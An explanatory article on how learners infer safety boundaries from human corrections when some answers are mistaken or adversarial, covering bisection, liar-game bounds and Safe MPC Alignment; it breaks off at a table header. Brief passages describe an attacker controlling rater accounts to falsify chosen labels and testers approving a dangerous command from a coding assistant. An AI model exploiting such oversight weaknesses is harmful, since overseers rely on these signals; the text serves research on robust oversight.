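# Learning safety boundaries when some overseer signals are wrong or adversarial

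## How does a system learn a safety boundary from corrections, and how can the corrections be wrong?

A safety boundary is the line between behaviour that an overseer accepts and behaviour that the overseer rejects. The overseer may be a person, a pool of paid raters or another computer system. Often nobody can write the line down in advance. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, mention a surgical robot, whose designers would struggle to write equations for how it must handle soft tissue, and a drone, whose acceptable speed near people depends on who they are. So engineers let the system learn the line from corrections. It acts or asks, and the overseer corrects it. When every correction is true, the simplest version of this problem has an exact solution that takes fairly little effort. False corrections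 make the problem harder and sometimes impossible to solve, whether they come from carelessness or from someone who wants the system to learn the wrong line.

### One safe setting among 1,024

Suppose a machine has 1,024 speed settings, numbered 0 to 1,023. Settings from 0 up to some unknown point are safe, and all higher settings are unsafe. The learner wants to find the highest safe setting. It can name any setting, and the overseer answers "safe" or "unsafe". In effect, the learner is asking a comparison question, which has the form "is the boundary below this point?" An answer of "unsafe" at 512 means the highest safe setting is below 512, and "safe" means it is 512 or higher.

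The fastest method is bisection, which always queries the middle of the remaining settings. Suppose the highest safe setting is 700. The learner queries 512 and the overseer labels it safe, which leaves the settings from 512 to 1,023. It then queries 768 (unsafe), 640 (safe), 704 (unsafe), 672, 688, 696 and 700 (all safe), and finally 702 and 701 (both unsafe). Only 700 is left. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so ten queries reduce 1,024 candidates to 1.

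No scheme can guarantee finding the boundary in nine questions. Nine answers, each "safe" or "unsafe", can form only 2⁹ = 512 different sequences. There are 1,024 possible boundaries, so at least two would produce the same sequence, and the learner could not tell them apart. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, give the general rule that, with truthful answers, Q yes-no questions suffice for N possibilities exactly when N is at most 2^Q. Doubling the number of settings therefore adds one question.

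### Corrections as cuts

Throughout that search, the learner keeps a hypothesis set, which contains every boundary still possible after the corrections so far. The set has 1,024 members at the start and 512 after one answer. A correction is any signal that removes members from the set.

Real safety boundaries rarely depend on a single quantity. Whether a robot's motion is acceptable may depend on its speed, its distance from people and the tilt of the tray it carries, each with its own weight. The hypothesis set is then a region in a space with one dimension per weight, and a correction cuts off part of that region. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a learner for robots that plan a short stretch of motion, carry out the first step and plan again. A person watching the robot gives only a direction, such as "turn left", without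 saying how far. The learner turns each direction into an inequality that the true weights must satisfy and discards all weights that violate it.

The cut always passes through the weights the robot is currently using. If those weights lie near an edge of the region, a cut may remove only a small part of it. Xie and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, and prove that with r weights each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. With four weights, 25 corrections are guaranteed to shrink the region to less than 1/1,024 of its original size. Bisecting a line reaches 1/1,024 in ten steps. In their user studies, which included a real robot arm pouring water, a few tens of corrections were enough.

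A stop signal rules out hypotheses in the same way as a steering command, though it seems to provide much less evidence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every human signal as a choice from a set of options, some of them unspoken. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the choice shows that the person ranks "what the robot did so far, followed by standing still" above "what the robot was about to do". The learner can then reject any hypothesis with the opposite ranking. Feldman and colleagues use stop signals more directly. A person ends any run that looks unsafe, and the learner marks as suspect all states close enough to the ones where the person intervened.

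A preference label records which of two behaviours a person prefers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again turns each label into an inequality, this time on the reward function, the formula the learner uses to score behaviour. The learner asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree, so either answer rules some out. A preference label is a weaker safety signal than a stop because it doesn't show whether the preferred behaviour is acceptable.

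### How many answers may be false, and which ones

All of this assumes that the overseer's answers are true. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the rules mathematicians have set for when the answerer may lie in a guessing game that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently. Some rule is necessary because, if the overseer may answer falsely at will, every sequence of answers fits every boundary and the learner finds out nothing. This literature calls any false answer a "lie", intended or not, though Pelc thinks "error" is usually the better word.

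Under a *fixed budget*, the overseer tells at most k lies, no matter how many questions the system asks. With k = 1, the overseer might misread the display once, on any question, and answer all the others correctly.

A *proportional budget* caps lies at a fraction r of all questions. If r is one tenth and the learner asks 20 questions, two answers may be false. The liar can tell both lies on the first two questions, where true answers would have eliminated three quarters of the settings.

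A *prefix-bounded budget* rules out that early burst because the limit on the fraction of lies applies after every answer. With r again one tenth, the first lie can come no earlier than the tenth answer, and the second no earlier than the twentieth.

Under *random noise*, each answer is false with probability p, independently of the rest, and there is no cap on the number of false answers. An overseer who hits the wrong button one time in ten has only about a 35% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake. Because any number of answers could be false, the learner can be confident of its result but never certain. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) defines the noise so that each repeat of a question draws an independent answer, which means that asking three times and taking the majority cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%.

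Repeating a question does not correct a *persistent error*. If the overseer's speed gauge is faulty at 512, the answer at 512 is wrong every time. Pelc models such permanent faults by forbidding the learner to repeat a question. Similarly, the algorithm in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) never compares the same two items twice within one of its search walks. On the speed dial, a persistent error can make the exact boundary impossible to find. Only the comparison question at 700 distinguishes a boundary of 699 from a boundary of 700, so if that answer is permanently wrong, no other comparison can correct it. The learner can overcome such errors if it may ask whether the boundary belongs to any set of settings it chooses. Pelc shows that search without repeats then tolerates fewer than 2^(M−3) lies for M settings, which is hardly a restriction for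 1,024 settings.

A fixed p is a simplification, since some questions are harder than others. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate β that represents the person's reliability. For two options whose rewards differ by d, the chance of picking the worse one is 1/(1 + e^(βd)). That is about 5% when βd is 3, about 27% when it is 1, and 50% when the options are equally good. Letting β go to infinity brings back the clean cuts of the error-free case. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model for comparisons, corrections and off signals. If judgements of speed work the same way, the last few questions of a bisection are the most likely to be answered wrongly, because they concern settings one or two notches from the boundary.

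### Why answers go wrong

An error model specifies how many answers are false and where they may occur, but not why. Similar-looking errors can have different causes. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five causes. Suppose a rater marks setting 600 "unsafe" when the right label is "safe". The rater may not have followed the instructions, out of fatigue or to finish quickly. The instructions may not have covered wet floors. The video clip may not show how fast the machine is moving. The rater may be more cautious than the designer. Or the rater may be a language model, in a job meant to collect human opinions. Retraining the rater helps with the first cause but not with unclear instructions.

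The cause of an error often suggests which error model fits. A rater who misreads a vague rule will probably misread it again, so ambiguity tends to produce persistent errors. A rater who has no idea but must choose anyway may well choose differently next time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists such forced answers among the reasons preference labels are misleading, and recommends an "unsure" option. Researchers can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking the same person the same question twice, but they rarely do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported this check.

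None of the simple error models fits fatigue well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of a coding assistant that asks its user to approve each command. The researchers inserted one clearly dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the probability of a false "safe" rose during the session instead of staying at a constant p. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, an average error rate can hide this kind of failure. A user who approves everything in a session of 50 harmless commands and one dangerous one is right 98% of the time.

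Many raters can also make errors in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label outputs under sustained strain may come to reward different answers than they would when rested. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such labels. If strain shifts all the raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more labels will not average out the error, even when each rater works alone. They offer this as a hypothesis and outline how to test it. The public evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking outputs.

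When an annotator is compromised, someone chooses the errors. An attacker who controls one in fifty rater accounts can falsify roughly 2% of the labels, and can choose to falsify the labels on the items that matter. A proportional budget, which caps the fraction of labels that can be false, describes this better than random noise does.

Overseers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Two diners, for example, may want a serving robot to keep different distances. Xie and colleagues, who study steering corrections, therefore represent what a user wants as a small region of acceptable weights. They assume only that corrections point the right way on average.

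### When the learner asks, and what it knows about the errors

Bisection is *adaptive*, meaning that each question depends on the earlier answers. In *batch* questioning, the learner fixes all its questions before it hears any answer, as when a company sends raters a whole file of output pairs. Even with a perfectly truthful overseer, a single batch needs 1,023 comparison questions, one for each pair of neighbouring settings, because no other comparison separates the two settings. With two batches, the learner needs only 62. It first asks about every 32nd setting, which takes 31 questions, and then about the 31 dividing points inside the block that remains.

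The loss comes from the type of question as much as from the batch. If we write the setting as a ten-digit binary number, ten questions of the form "is the fourth digit a 1?" identify it in a single batch. Somebody who already knew the boundary could answer those questions, but an overseer who watches a machine run at one speed can say only whether that speed is "safe" or "unsafe". When learning from observed behaviour, then, choosing each question in light of earlier answers cuts the number of questions by a factor of about a hundred, even if every answer is true. Dhagat and colleagues note that batches also help a liar, who sees all the questions before answering any.

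The classical results assume that the learner knows the error level (k, r or p) beforehand and uses it to decide when the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough to reject it. With an *unknown budget*, the learner has to guess. If it allows for one lie and the overseer tells two, it may reject the true boundary. If it allows for five and the overseer tells none, it wastes questions checking for lies. It may not be able to detect either mistake from the answers.

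### Planning for the worst liar

The budget models make no assumption about how the liar places the lies, so they suit malicious overseers. Nobody has a probability distribution for what an attacker will do, and an attacker who learns which distribution the defender assumed can depart from it. A strategy that works for every permitted placement of lies also works against this attacker, as long as the lies stay within the cap.

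The drawback of this worst-case analysis is that it assumes an unusually powerful liar, who knows the true boundary and the learner's method, lies only when it does damage, and coordinates all the false answers towards one goal. Research on learning from corrupted examples makes similar assumptions. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) describes two standard adversaries. The "malicious" adversary can replace a random share of the examples and tailor each replacement to the current state of the learning algorithm. The "nasty" adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Theorists still use both, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) examines to what extent a method that withstands the malicious adversary can also withstand the nasty one.

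A rater with a grudge generally sees only the items on one screen, not the algorithm's state or other raters' answers. A tired rater makes mistakes without intending to mislead. Worst-case figures assume an adversary who sees the whole learning process, so they can overstate the number of questions a learner needs with overseers like these. In 2002, Pelc found it hard to think of a practical case of intentional lying outside wartime. Training on labels from strangers has since provided one, but those strangers do not necessarily see as much as the assumed adversary.

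## What does one wrong correction do to a learner that trusts them all?

Bisection needs only ten questions to find the boundary among 1,024 settings because it treats every answer as correct and never rechecks the half it discards. A single false answer, even an honest mistake by the overseer, makes the learner discard the half that contains the true boundary.

### One flipped answer out of ten

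Suppose again that the highest safe setting is 700, but this time the overseer answers "unsafe" to the first question, at 512. The learner keeps settings 0 to 511. It then queries 256, 384, 448, 480, 496, 504, 508, 510 and 511, and the overseer truthfully answers "safe" each time. The search ends at 511, which is 189 settings too low.

Suppose the limit is 300 and the overseer wrongly answers "safe" at 512. The learner then keeps the range 512 to 1,023. The overseer truthfully answers "unsafe" to the next nine queries, which run from 768 down to 513, so the search ends at 512, which is 212 settings too high.

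In both searches, nine true answers don't correct the error caused by one false answer. The learner finds no contradiction, because it asks only about settings that the earlier answers left open. Telling 1,024 settings apart takes all ten answers, so none is left to check the others.

The damage depends on which answer is false. Before question j the learner has 1,024/2^(j−1) candidates, and a false answer makes it keep the wrong half. If the other answers are true, it ends at the edge of that half, as close to the true boundary as it can still get. The error is at most 1,024/2^j settings, which is 512 for the first question, 32 for the fifth and 1 for the last. The actual error is the distance, give or take one, between the true boundary and the setting the learner asked about in that question. An overseer who can't quite tell 698 from 701 therefore causes only small errors. Someone who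 presses the wrong button may do so at any question, and a saboteur would pick the question where a false answer causes the largest error.

Wu (2017), in *Two Error Bounds of Imperfect Binary Search*, calculated the expected error when every answer has the same probability ε of being wrong. With n settings, the expected error is at most εn, half of which comes from the first question. Averaged over all positions of the boundary, it is εn(0.5 + ε)/(1 + ε). For 1,024 settings and a 10% error rate, the expected error is at most about 102 settings and averages about 56.

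The answers that follow an early false answer can be evidence that it was false. In both examples, the next nine answers were identical and all pointed the other way. A truthful overseer produces that pattern only when the limit is 511 or 512, which are 2 of the 1,024 settings. Suppose that one first answer in a hundred is false, that all limits are equally likely and that the later answers are true. Then, after such a run of nine, the first answer is about five times as likely to be false as true.

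*Bug-locating Method based on Statistical Testing for Quantum Programs* (2024) uses this sign in a binary search for the faulty part of a program. After a long run of answers in one direction, the search rechecks the last answer that pointed the other way and returns to it if it was wrong. Checking that one answer is enough because, on the speed dial for example, if an "unsafe" at 768 was false, a later "unsafe" at 640 must have been false too.

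The sign is clearest after an early flip, when the damage can be greatest. It is almost useless after a late flip because short runs are normal. The truthful search for 700, for example, contained a run of four. Plain bisection doesn't look for runs anyway.

### How Safe MPC Alignment turns a push into a cut

Robots that learn from steering corrections can also treat every correction as right. Xie and colleagues call their method for such robots Safe MPC Alignment. MPC stands for model predictive control, which means planning a short stretch of motion at a time.

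The robot judges the safety of a plan ξ with the formula

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ),

and treats the plan as safe if g(ξ) is zero or less. The φs are features of the plan, which the designer chooses, and the θs are the r weights that the robot has to learn. In a test with a simulated pendulum, for example, the true rule was that 0.6 times the angle plus 1 times the angular speed must not exceed 3. The learner knew the 3 and had to find the 0.6 and the 1.

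The robot then picks the plan with the lowest score B = J − γ ln(−g), where J measures how badly or wastefully the plan does the task. The logarithm makes the score rise steeply as a plan approaches the safety boundary, so the robot stays away from the boundary. A larger γ makes the robot more cautious.

Each correction yields two inequalities. The *direction cut* assumes that a push lowers B, calculated with the person's own weights. Half of all possible pushes do this, so the person doesn't have to be precise. The *timing cut* assumes that people step in before the robot leaves the safe region, while the current plan still satisfies their constraint. Both inequalities are linear in the weights, so each one cuts the hypothesis set along a plane, and the learner keeps only the weights that satisfy both.

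The direction cut passes through the robot's current weights because the current plan is already the best one under them. To a first approximation, no small push makes that plan better or worse under those weights, so they lie on the boundary between the weights under which the push helps and those under which it hurts. The robot can choose where a cut falls by choosing its current weights, but it can't choose which way the cut faces.

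Xie and colleagues chose the centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid over the centre of mass, which is very hard to compute in many dimensions, and the centre of the largest inscribed ball, which has no guarantee on how much volume each correction removes. For the ellipsoid's centre, a theorem from the 1980s guarantees that at most 1 − 1/r of the volume survives each correction.

The cap on corrections follows from this. True corrections never remove the small region of weights that the person would accept. If that region contains a ball of radius ρ, the hypothesis set can't become smaller than the ball. The learner must therefore finish within

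K = ln(volume of the ball / starting volume) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. In the pendulum test, both weights started out anywhere between −6 and 2, and ρ was 0.02. Xie and colleagues give the cap as 17.28. Their formula actually yields about 15.6, because the printed figure seems to leave out the π in the area of a disc. On the other hand, the theorem is slightly too optimistic for two weights. If the hypothesis set is a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area instead of 1/2. A cap of "about 17" is best read as a rough figure.

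### How well it works

In Xie and colleagues' 50 simulated pendulum runs, the method needed 11.76 ± 2.14 corrections. Gradient matching, which uses the size of each push as well as its direction and adjusts the weights gradually, needed 240.38 ± 120.70. The ellipsoid accounts for little of this difference, since picking a random point from the hypothesis set instead took 11.88 ± 3.50 corrections. Its benefits are the guarantee and a less variable count. On a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights and a more complicated boundary, the method needed 25 to 30 corrections.

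All of these simulated corrections pointed the right way, so the twentyfold advantage has been shown only for a truthful overseer. The learner that makes cuts may be more vulnerable to a false correction, because a cut is permanent, while one false push would move the gradient learner's weights by a small step that later pushes could reverse. Xie and colleagues did not run the comparison with false corrections.

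Real people did make mistakes in a study with fifteen participants. Each played two simulation games, with ten trials per game. They taught a drone to fly through a gate whose position it wasn't given, and a robot arm to pass its gripper through a narrow slot. Each participant then had five trials to teach a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving.

| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
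|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm and slot | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

These are good results for novices, but the convergence theorem explains little of them. The games had 20 weights, and for that many the theorem guarantees only that 16 corrections leave at most 44% of the original volume. People were evidently satisfied long before the learner had precisely determined the weights. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) reported the same pattern for an earlier method of this kind, which learns a cost function instead of a safety constraint. In its pendulum simulation, the motion settled after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. Similarly, the drone learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were above the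 gate and it never approached the bottom edge.

The percentages imply that about 16 of 150 trials failed in each game, and 12 of 75 on the real arm. Xie and colleagues say wrong cuts were the main reason for failure in their user studies. In their example, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and never got the drone back on course. They add that failed drone trials usually contained many wrong corrections, which suggests that people could often recover from one. That is plausible when many weights produce acceptable motion, because a wrong cut can remove the person's weights and still leave others that work for the task. The published results don't include a count of wrong corrections, so they don't show how many a typical trial can contain and still succeed.

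### Right on average, but cut one at a time

The theory requires corrections to point the right way only on average, which seems to allow for some mistakes. But the printed algorithm makes a separate cut for every correction, and in both games the robot updated its constraint as soon as the program detected a keypress. When Xie and colleagues discuss their failures, they describe each cut as based on an average of several corrections, but the algorithm has no averaging step.

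If each push can go only one of two ways, as with the pendulum, and a person pushes the wrong way 40% of the time, the average push still points in the right direction, so the assumption holds. Yet the chance that twelve pushes in a row are all correct is about 1 in 460, and even with an error rate of 10% it is only 28%. The guarantee that the learner keeps the person's weights therefore requires either every correction to be right or a cut based on a true average.

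Jin and colleagues' method allows the learner to average several corrections before making each cut. The person can give these corrections during one run of the robot or over several runs of the same plan. With a 10% error rate and independent mistakes, combining three pushes per cut would raise the chance of twelve correct cuts from 28% to about 71%, but it would take 36 pushes instead of 12. Averaging wouldn't help if the person had misunderstood which key meant "up", because they would repeat the same mistake.

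A push can also be wrong in its timing. If the person reacts late, when the robot's plan already crosses the safety boundary, the timing cut treats an unsafe plan as safe and removes the person's weights, even though the push was in the right direction. Xie and colleagues mention possible delays between the recorded correction and the robot's state as one cause of failures on the real arm. They don't trace those failures to the timing cut, but that is a likely way for delays to cause them.

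It is unclear how often real corrections are wrong in either sense. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed people's interventions in robot manipulation and found that they were suboptimal and sometimes conflicted with the robot's own policy during training. A clumsy push in roughly the right direction still gives a correct direction cut, so this is weaker evidence against cutting than it looks. But it does make it hard to assume that a long series of corrections will be faultless.

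### Why the true constraint never comes back

Each update keeps only the weights that are in both the old hypothesis set and the new cut, so weights removed by one false correction never return, however many true corrections follow. In their later work on preference labels, Xie and colleagues state as a lemma that one false label in a batch excludes the person's true reward function from that batch's cut and from every later hypothesis set. They describe earlier cutting methods, including their own, as highly vulnerable to false data, and replace them with conservative cuts, which remove a hypothesis only after several contradictions.

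This weakness also appears outside robotics. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) discusses a rental website that sets a price for each flat, observes only whether the customer books, and uses the results to narrow down the possible formulas for what customers will pay. One customer who acts out of character can cause the website to rule out the correct formula, and recovering from the mistake is hard with only yes-or-no answers.

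*Q-OIL* avoids permanent damage by letting the influence of human interventions fade as they become rarer, until the robot is again learning from the reward for its task. This works because the task has its own reward, but a robot learning a safety constraint from a person has no other source to learn it from.

### Could the learner notice?

Safe MPC Alignment does check for one kind of failure, which Xie and colleagues call misspecification, where the designer's starting range doesn't contain the person's weights. They prove that the hypothesis set then collapses onto the outer edge of the starting range. If the learner uses all its allowed corrections and its weights end up very close to that edge, the algorithm reports misspecification. In a pendulum test with a starting range that was too small, the weights moved towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

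The proof by Xie and colleagues can be adapted to show what this check does after a false correction, a case they don't consider. The adaptation treats the hypothesis set just after the false cut as a new starting range. If the cut has removed all the weights the person would accept, this range is misspecified, so the set must collapse onto the range's edge. The person's weights satisfy every other inequality, so the collapse can only happen on the part of the edge that the false cut created. The bisection that ended at 511 did the same thing in one dimension.

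The algorithm, however, compares the final weights only with the *original* range. In the pendulum test, the learner's first cut passes through the middle of the range, where both weights are −2. Suppose a false push makes it keep only the half in which the second weight is below −2, although the true value is 1. True corrections then move the learner towards the line where the second weight equals −2, which is 4 units from both limits of that weight. Unless the search finishes at one end of that line, the check finds nothing wrong and the algorithm returns the bad weights. If it does finish at an end, the algorithm reports that the starting range was too small, and the designer would then widen the range even though a single false keypress caused the problem.

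The person watching may see that the robot still misbehaves, but this doesn't show which correction is responsible. A better clue would be an early correction that still forms part of the boundary of the final hypothesis set, which is the counterpart of a long run of identical answers. This wouldn't prove the correction wrong, because an early correction can land close to the truth by chance.

Xie and colleagues suggest that future work could screen out mistaken corrections statistically before cutting, or add some slack to each inequality. A little slack would keep the person's weights from being cut out by a push that was slightly off, but probably not by an "up" that should have been a "down".

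## How many extra questions does a fixed number of lies cost?

Plain bisection finds the highest safe setting among 1,024 in 10 questions, but it cannot recover from a false answer because it asks no extra questions to check the answers. Tolerating one lie takes 14 questions, wherever the lie falls. Tolerating two takes 18, and three takes 21. These totals are exact minimums when the learner knows the maximum number of lies, k, and may ask any yes-no question. If it can ask only comparison questions, it needs at most k more.

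### The Rényi–Ulam game

These figures come from research on a guessing game. One player thinks of a number, the other asks yes-no questions to find it, and some of the answers may be false. In the version Alfréd Rényi described in 1961, a given percentage of the answers are wrong because the person answering "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". He had practical uses in mind, such as finding the faulty part of a machine with imperfect tests, or diagnosing an illness from laboratory results that are sometimes wrong.

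In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam posed a version with a fixed number of lies. Someone thinks of a number between one and a million. Twenty questions are enough to find it if every answer is true, and Ulam asked how many it takes if the person may lie once or twice. Rényi had also moved on to a fixed number of lies by then, but that work appeared in Hungarian in 1976 and in English only in 1984. Most later papers credited Ulam alone. Pelc admits he didn't know of Rényi's contribution when he wrote a dozen papers on the subject.

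The main mathematical tools came from engineering. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Block coding with noiseless feedback*, Berlekamp (1964) studied messages sent over an unreliable line when the receiver can report back what arrived. This is the same problem as the game. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) extends the game to predicting a sequence of outcomes.

### Counting the possible answers

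We can find a lower limit on the number of questions by counting, as we did for truthful answers. Suppose the learner has a strategy that always uses q questions, and the highest safe setting is 700. If the overseer never lies, this setting produces one sequence of answers. If the overseer lies once, the lie can be on any of the q questions, which gives q more sequences. The overseer can lie twice in q(q − 1)/2 ways and, in general, i times in C(q, i) ways, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q.

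All these sequences are different, even though each question may depend on earlier answers. Before the first question where two patterns of lies differ, the answers are identical, so the learner asks the same question under both patterns. The answer to that question is true under one pattern and false under the other.

Each setting therefore accounts for C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k) sequences. No sequence can belong to two settings, because the learner couldn't tell them apart. Only 2^q sequences exist, so a strategy for N settings can work only if

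N × [C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k)] ≤ 2^q.

For one lie, the sum in brackets is q + 1. With 13 questions, 1,024 settings would need 1,024 × 14 = 14,336 sequences, but only 8,192 exist. With 14 questions, they would need 15,360, and 16,384 exist. Allowing for one lie therefore requires at least 14 questions.

For more lies, it is easier to divide both sides by 1,024. With two lies, 17 questions require 154 sequences per setting, but only 128 are available. At 18 questions, 172 are required and 256 are available. With three lies, 20 questions require 1,351 sequences per setting, but only 1,024 are available. At 21 questions, 1,562 are required and 2,048 are available. Two lies therefore require at least 18 questions, and three require at least 21.

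### Asking everything several times

The obvious defence is to ask each question of an ordinary bisection 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer, which is correct if there are at most k lies. For 1,024 settings, this takes 30 questions for one lie, 50 for two and 70 for three.

The learner can skip some of these questions by stopping as soon as k + 1 answers agree. At least one of those k + 1 identical answers must be true, so they all are. Any answers that disagree with them are lies, and there are at most k lies in the entire search. The worst case is therefore 10(k + 1) + k questions, or 21, 32 and 43 for k = 1, 2 and 3.

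This is still far above the counting bound because repetition checks each answer separately. With one lie allowed, the learner asks a second question to confirm each of ten answers, although at least nine of them were true. Dhagat and colleagues prove that a learner who may ask only for single binary digits of the setting can do no better than repetition. An answer about the fourth digit cannot contradict an answer about the seventh, so the liar can concentrate on whichever digit the learner has checked least. To do better, the learner needs questions whose answers can contradict one another.

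### Weighing the settings

Berlekamp's method uses each new answer to check several old ones. The learner counts how many answers contradict each setting and makes a conservative cut, removing a setting only when its count exceeds k. The learner also weights each remaining setting by the number of ways the overseer could still answer if that setting were right. A setting with ℓ lies left and j questions to go has weight C(j, 0) + … + C(j, ℓ). When k = 1, a setting that fits every answer so far has weight j + 1, and a setting that contradicts one answer has weight 1.

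The total weight that would remain after "safe" and the total that would remain after "unsafe" add up to the total before the question. An adversary can always give the answer that leaves the larger total. If the total with j questions left is above 2^j, the adversary can keep it above the limit after every question, and more than one setting remains at the end. The learner's best policy is therefore to ask the question that splits the weight as evenly as possible.

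With this rule, the learner can recover from the lie that misled plain bisection, where the overseer answered "unsafe" at 512 although the highest safe setting was 700. The learner now has 14 questions and allows for one lie, so the starting weight is 1,024 × 15 = 15,360.

| Query | Answer | Settings that fit every answer | Settings that contradict one answer | Total weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
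| 512 | unsafe (false) | 0–511 | 512–1,023 | 7,680 | 8,192 |
| 277 | safe | 277–511 | 0–276, 512–1,023 | 3,844 | 4,096 |
| 405 | safe | 405–511 | 277–404, 512–1,023 | 1,924 | 2,048 |
| 478 | safe | 478–511 | 405–477, 512–1,023 | 959 | 1,024 |
| 578 | safe | none | 478–511, 578–1,023 | 480 | 512 |

Plain bisection would have asked its second question at 256. The weighted method asks at 277 because the 512 settings in the upper half of the dial have not been ruled out, and each survives a "safe" answer with a weight of 1. Querying 277 leaves a total weight of 235 × 13 + 277 + 512 = 3,844 after "safe" and 277 × 13 + 235 = 3,836 after "unsafe", the most even split possible with whole settings.

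The third and fourth questions work the same way. Each "safe" answer shrinks the group of settings that fit every answer, while the upper half keeps its weight. After four questions, only 34 settings fit every answer. They weigh 11 each, for a total of 374, while the upper half weighs 512. The point that splits the total weight evenly is now above 512, so the fifth question tests setting 578, which is in the half that plain bisection had discarded.

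The answer there is "safe", and no setting fits all five answers. One of them must be false, so the overseer has no lies left. The learner doesn't yet know whether the first or the fifth answer was the lie, but it can finish with ordinary bisection, because 480 settings remain and its nine remaining questions can handle up to 512. The search ends at 700 after 14 questions.

### When the learner can reach the bound

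The counting bound is a lower limit, and a strategy that meets it needs nearly even splits at every question, which aren't always possible. With five settings and one lie, the bound permits five questions, since 5 × 6 = 30 is less than 32. But the first question can split the settings no more evenly than two and three. If the answer favours the group of three, the weight is 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, which exceeds the limit of 16 with four questions left. Five settings therefore take six questions.

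In 1987 Pelc completely solved the case of one lie. For an even number of settings, the learner can always reach the bound. For an odd number, the learner needs to meet a slightly stricter condition, that N(q + 1) + (q − 1) is at most 2^q.

This settled Ulam's original question for one lie. With 24 questions, a million numbers would need 25 million answer sequences, and fewer than 17 million exist. With 25 questions, they would need 26 million, and more than 33 million exist. Earlier work had narrowed the answer to 25 or 26, and Pelc's theorem shows that 25 is enough.

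*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a much shorter proof. In its strategy for 1,024 settings, the learner first asks for the ten binary digits. Suppose the setting is 700 and the overseer lies about the first digit, so the answers spell out 188. The number 188 fits all ten answers, and ten other numbers, including 700, differ from it in one digit. With four questions left, the weight is 5 + 10 = 15, just under the limit of 16.

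The learner now asks whether the setting is in a group of five numbers, 188 and four of the others. A "no" leaves seven numbers, because 188 and the six numbers outside the group each contradict exactly one answer. The overseer has then used its lie, so three questions are enough to separate them. A "yes" leaves the five numbers in the group, with a total weight of 4 + 4 = 8. The learner next asks whether the setting is either 188 or a particular one of the other four. After a "no", four numbers remain, and two truthful answers separate them. After a "yes", the learner asks whether the setting is 188, and then needs at most one more question.

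The numbers that already contradict an answer weigh only 1 each, so the learner can add or leave out a few of them to balance a question that the heavier number would otherwise make uneven. Balancing is harder when more lies are allowed, because there are several sizes of weight and the heaviest come first. In 1992 Joel Spencer proved that, for any fixed number of lies k and a large enough search, the learner can always finish if it can keep the weight within the limit through its first k questions. When the number of settings is a power of two and large enough, the first k questions can split everything exactly in half, so the learner reaches the counting bound.

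The result covers only "large enough" numbers of settings, but other mathematicians have worked out the small cases. According to Pelc, the only exceptions among powers of two are 4 settings for two lies, and 4, 8 and 32 settings for three lies. Each exception requires one extra question. Since 1,024 isn't among them, 14, 18 and 21 are the true minimums.

Pelc also found that, with one lie and more than three settings, the minimum number of questions stays the same even if the learner may never repeat a question. Fourteen questions are therefore enough even if the one false answer comes from a permanent fault that would recur if the question were repeated. This requires an overseer who can answer questions about arbitrary groups of settings.

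### When the overseer can only judge one speed

An overseer who judges a machine by watching it run can answer only comparison questions. The search for 700 took 14 questions, all of them comparisons, but that one search doesn't prove that 14 comparisons are always enough.

Rivest, Meyer and colleagues (1980) proved this guarantee in *Coping with errors in binary search procedures*. They first replaced the separate settings with a continuous line. The weight on either side of a cut changes smoothly as the cut moves, so some cut divides the weight exactly in half. A comparison question is then as good as any other yes-no question. After q questions, the region that may contain the boundary has shrunk to [C(q, 0) + … + C(q, k)]/2^q of its original length, and no other yes-no questions could shrink it further.

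When the method returns to a dial with separate settings, the surviving region may still consist of several pieces, because a piece that contradicts an early answer can survive alongside one that contradicts a late answer. Rivest and colleagues show that k more comparison questions always reduce the pieces to one, so the total is at most k above the counting bound.

| Lies allowed | Any yes-no question | Comparison questions only | Repeat until k + 1 answers agree | Ask everything 2k + 1 times |
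|---|---|---|---|---|
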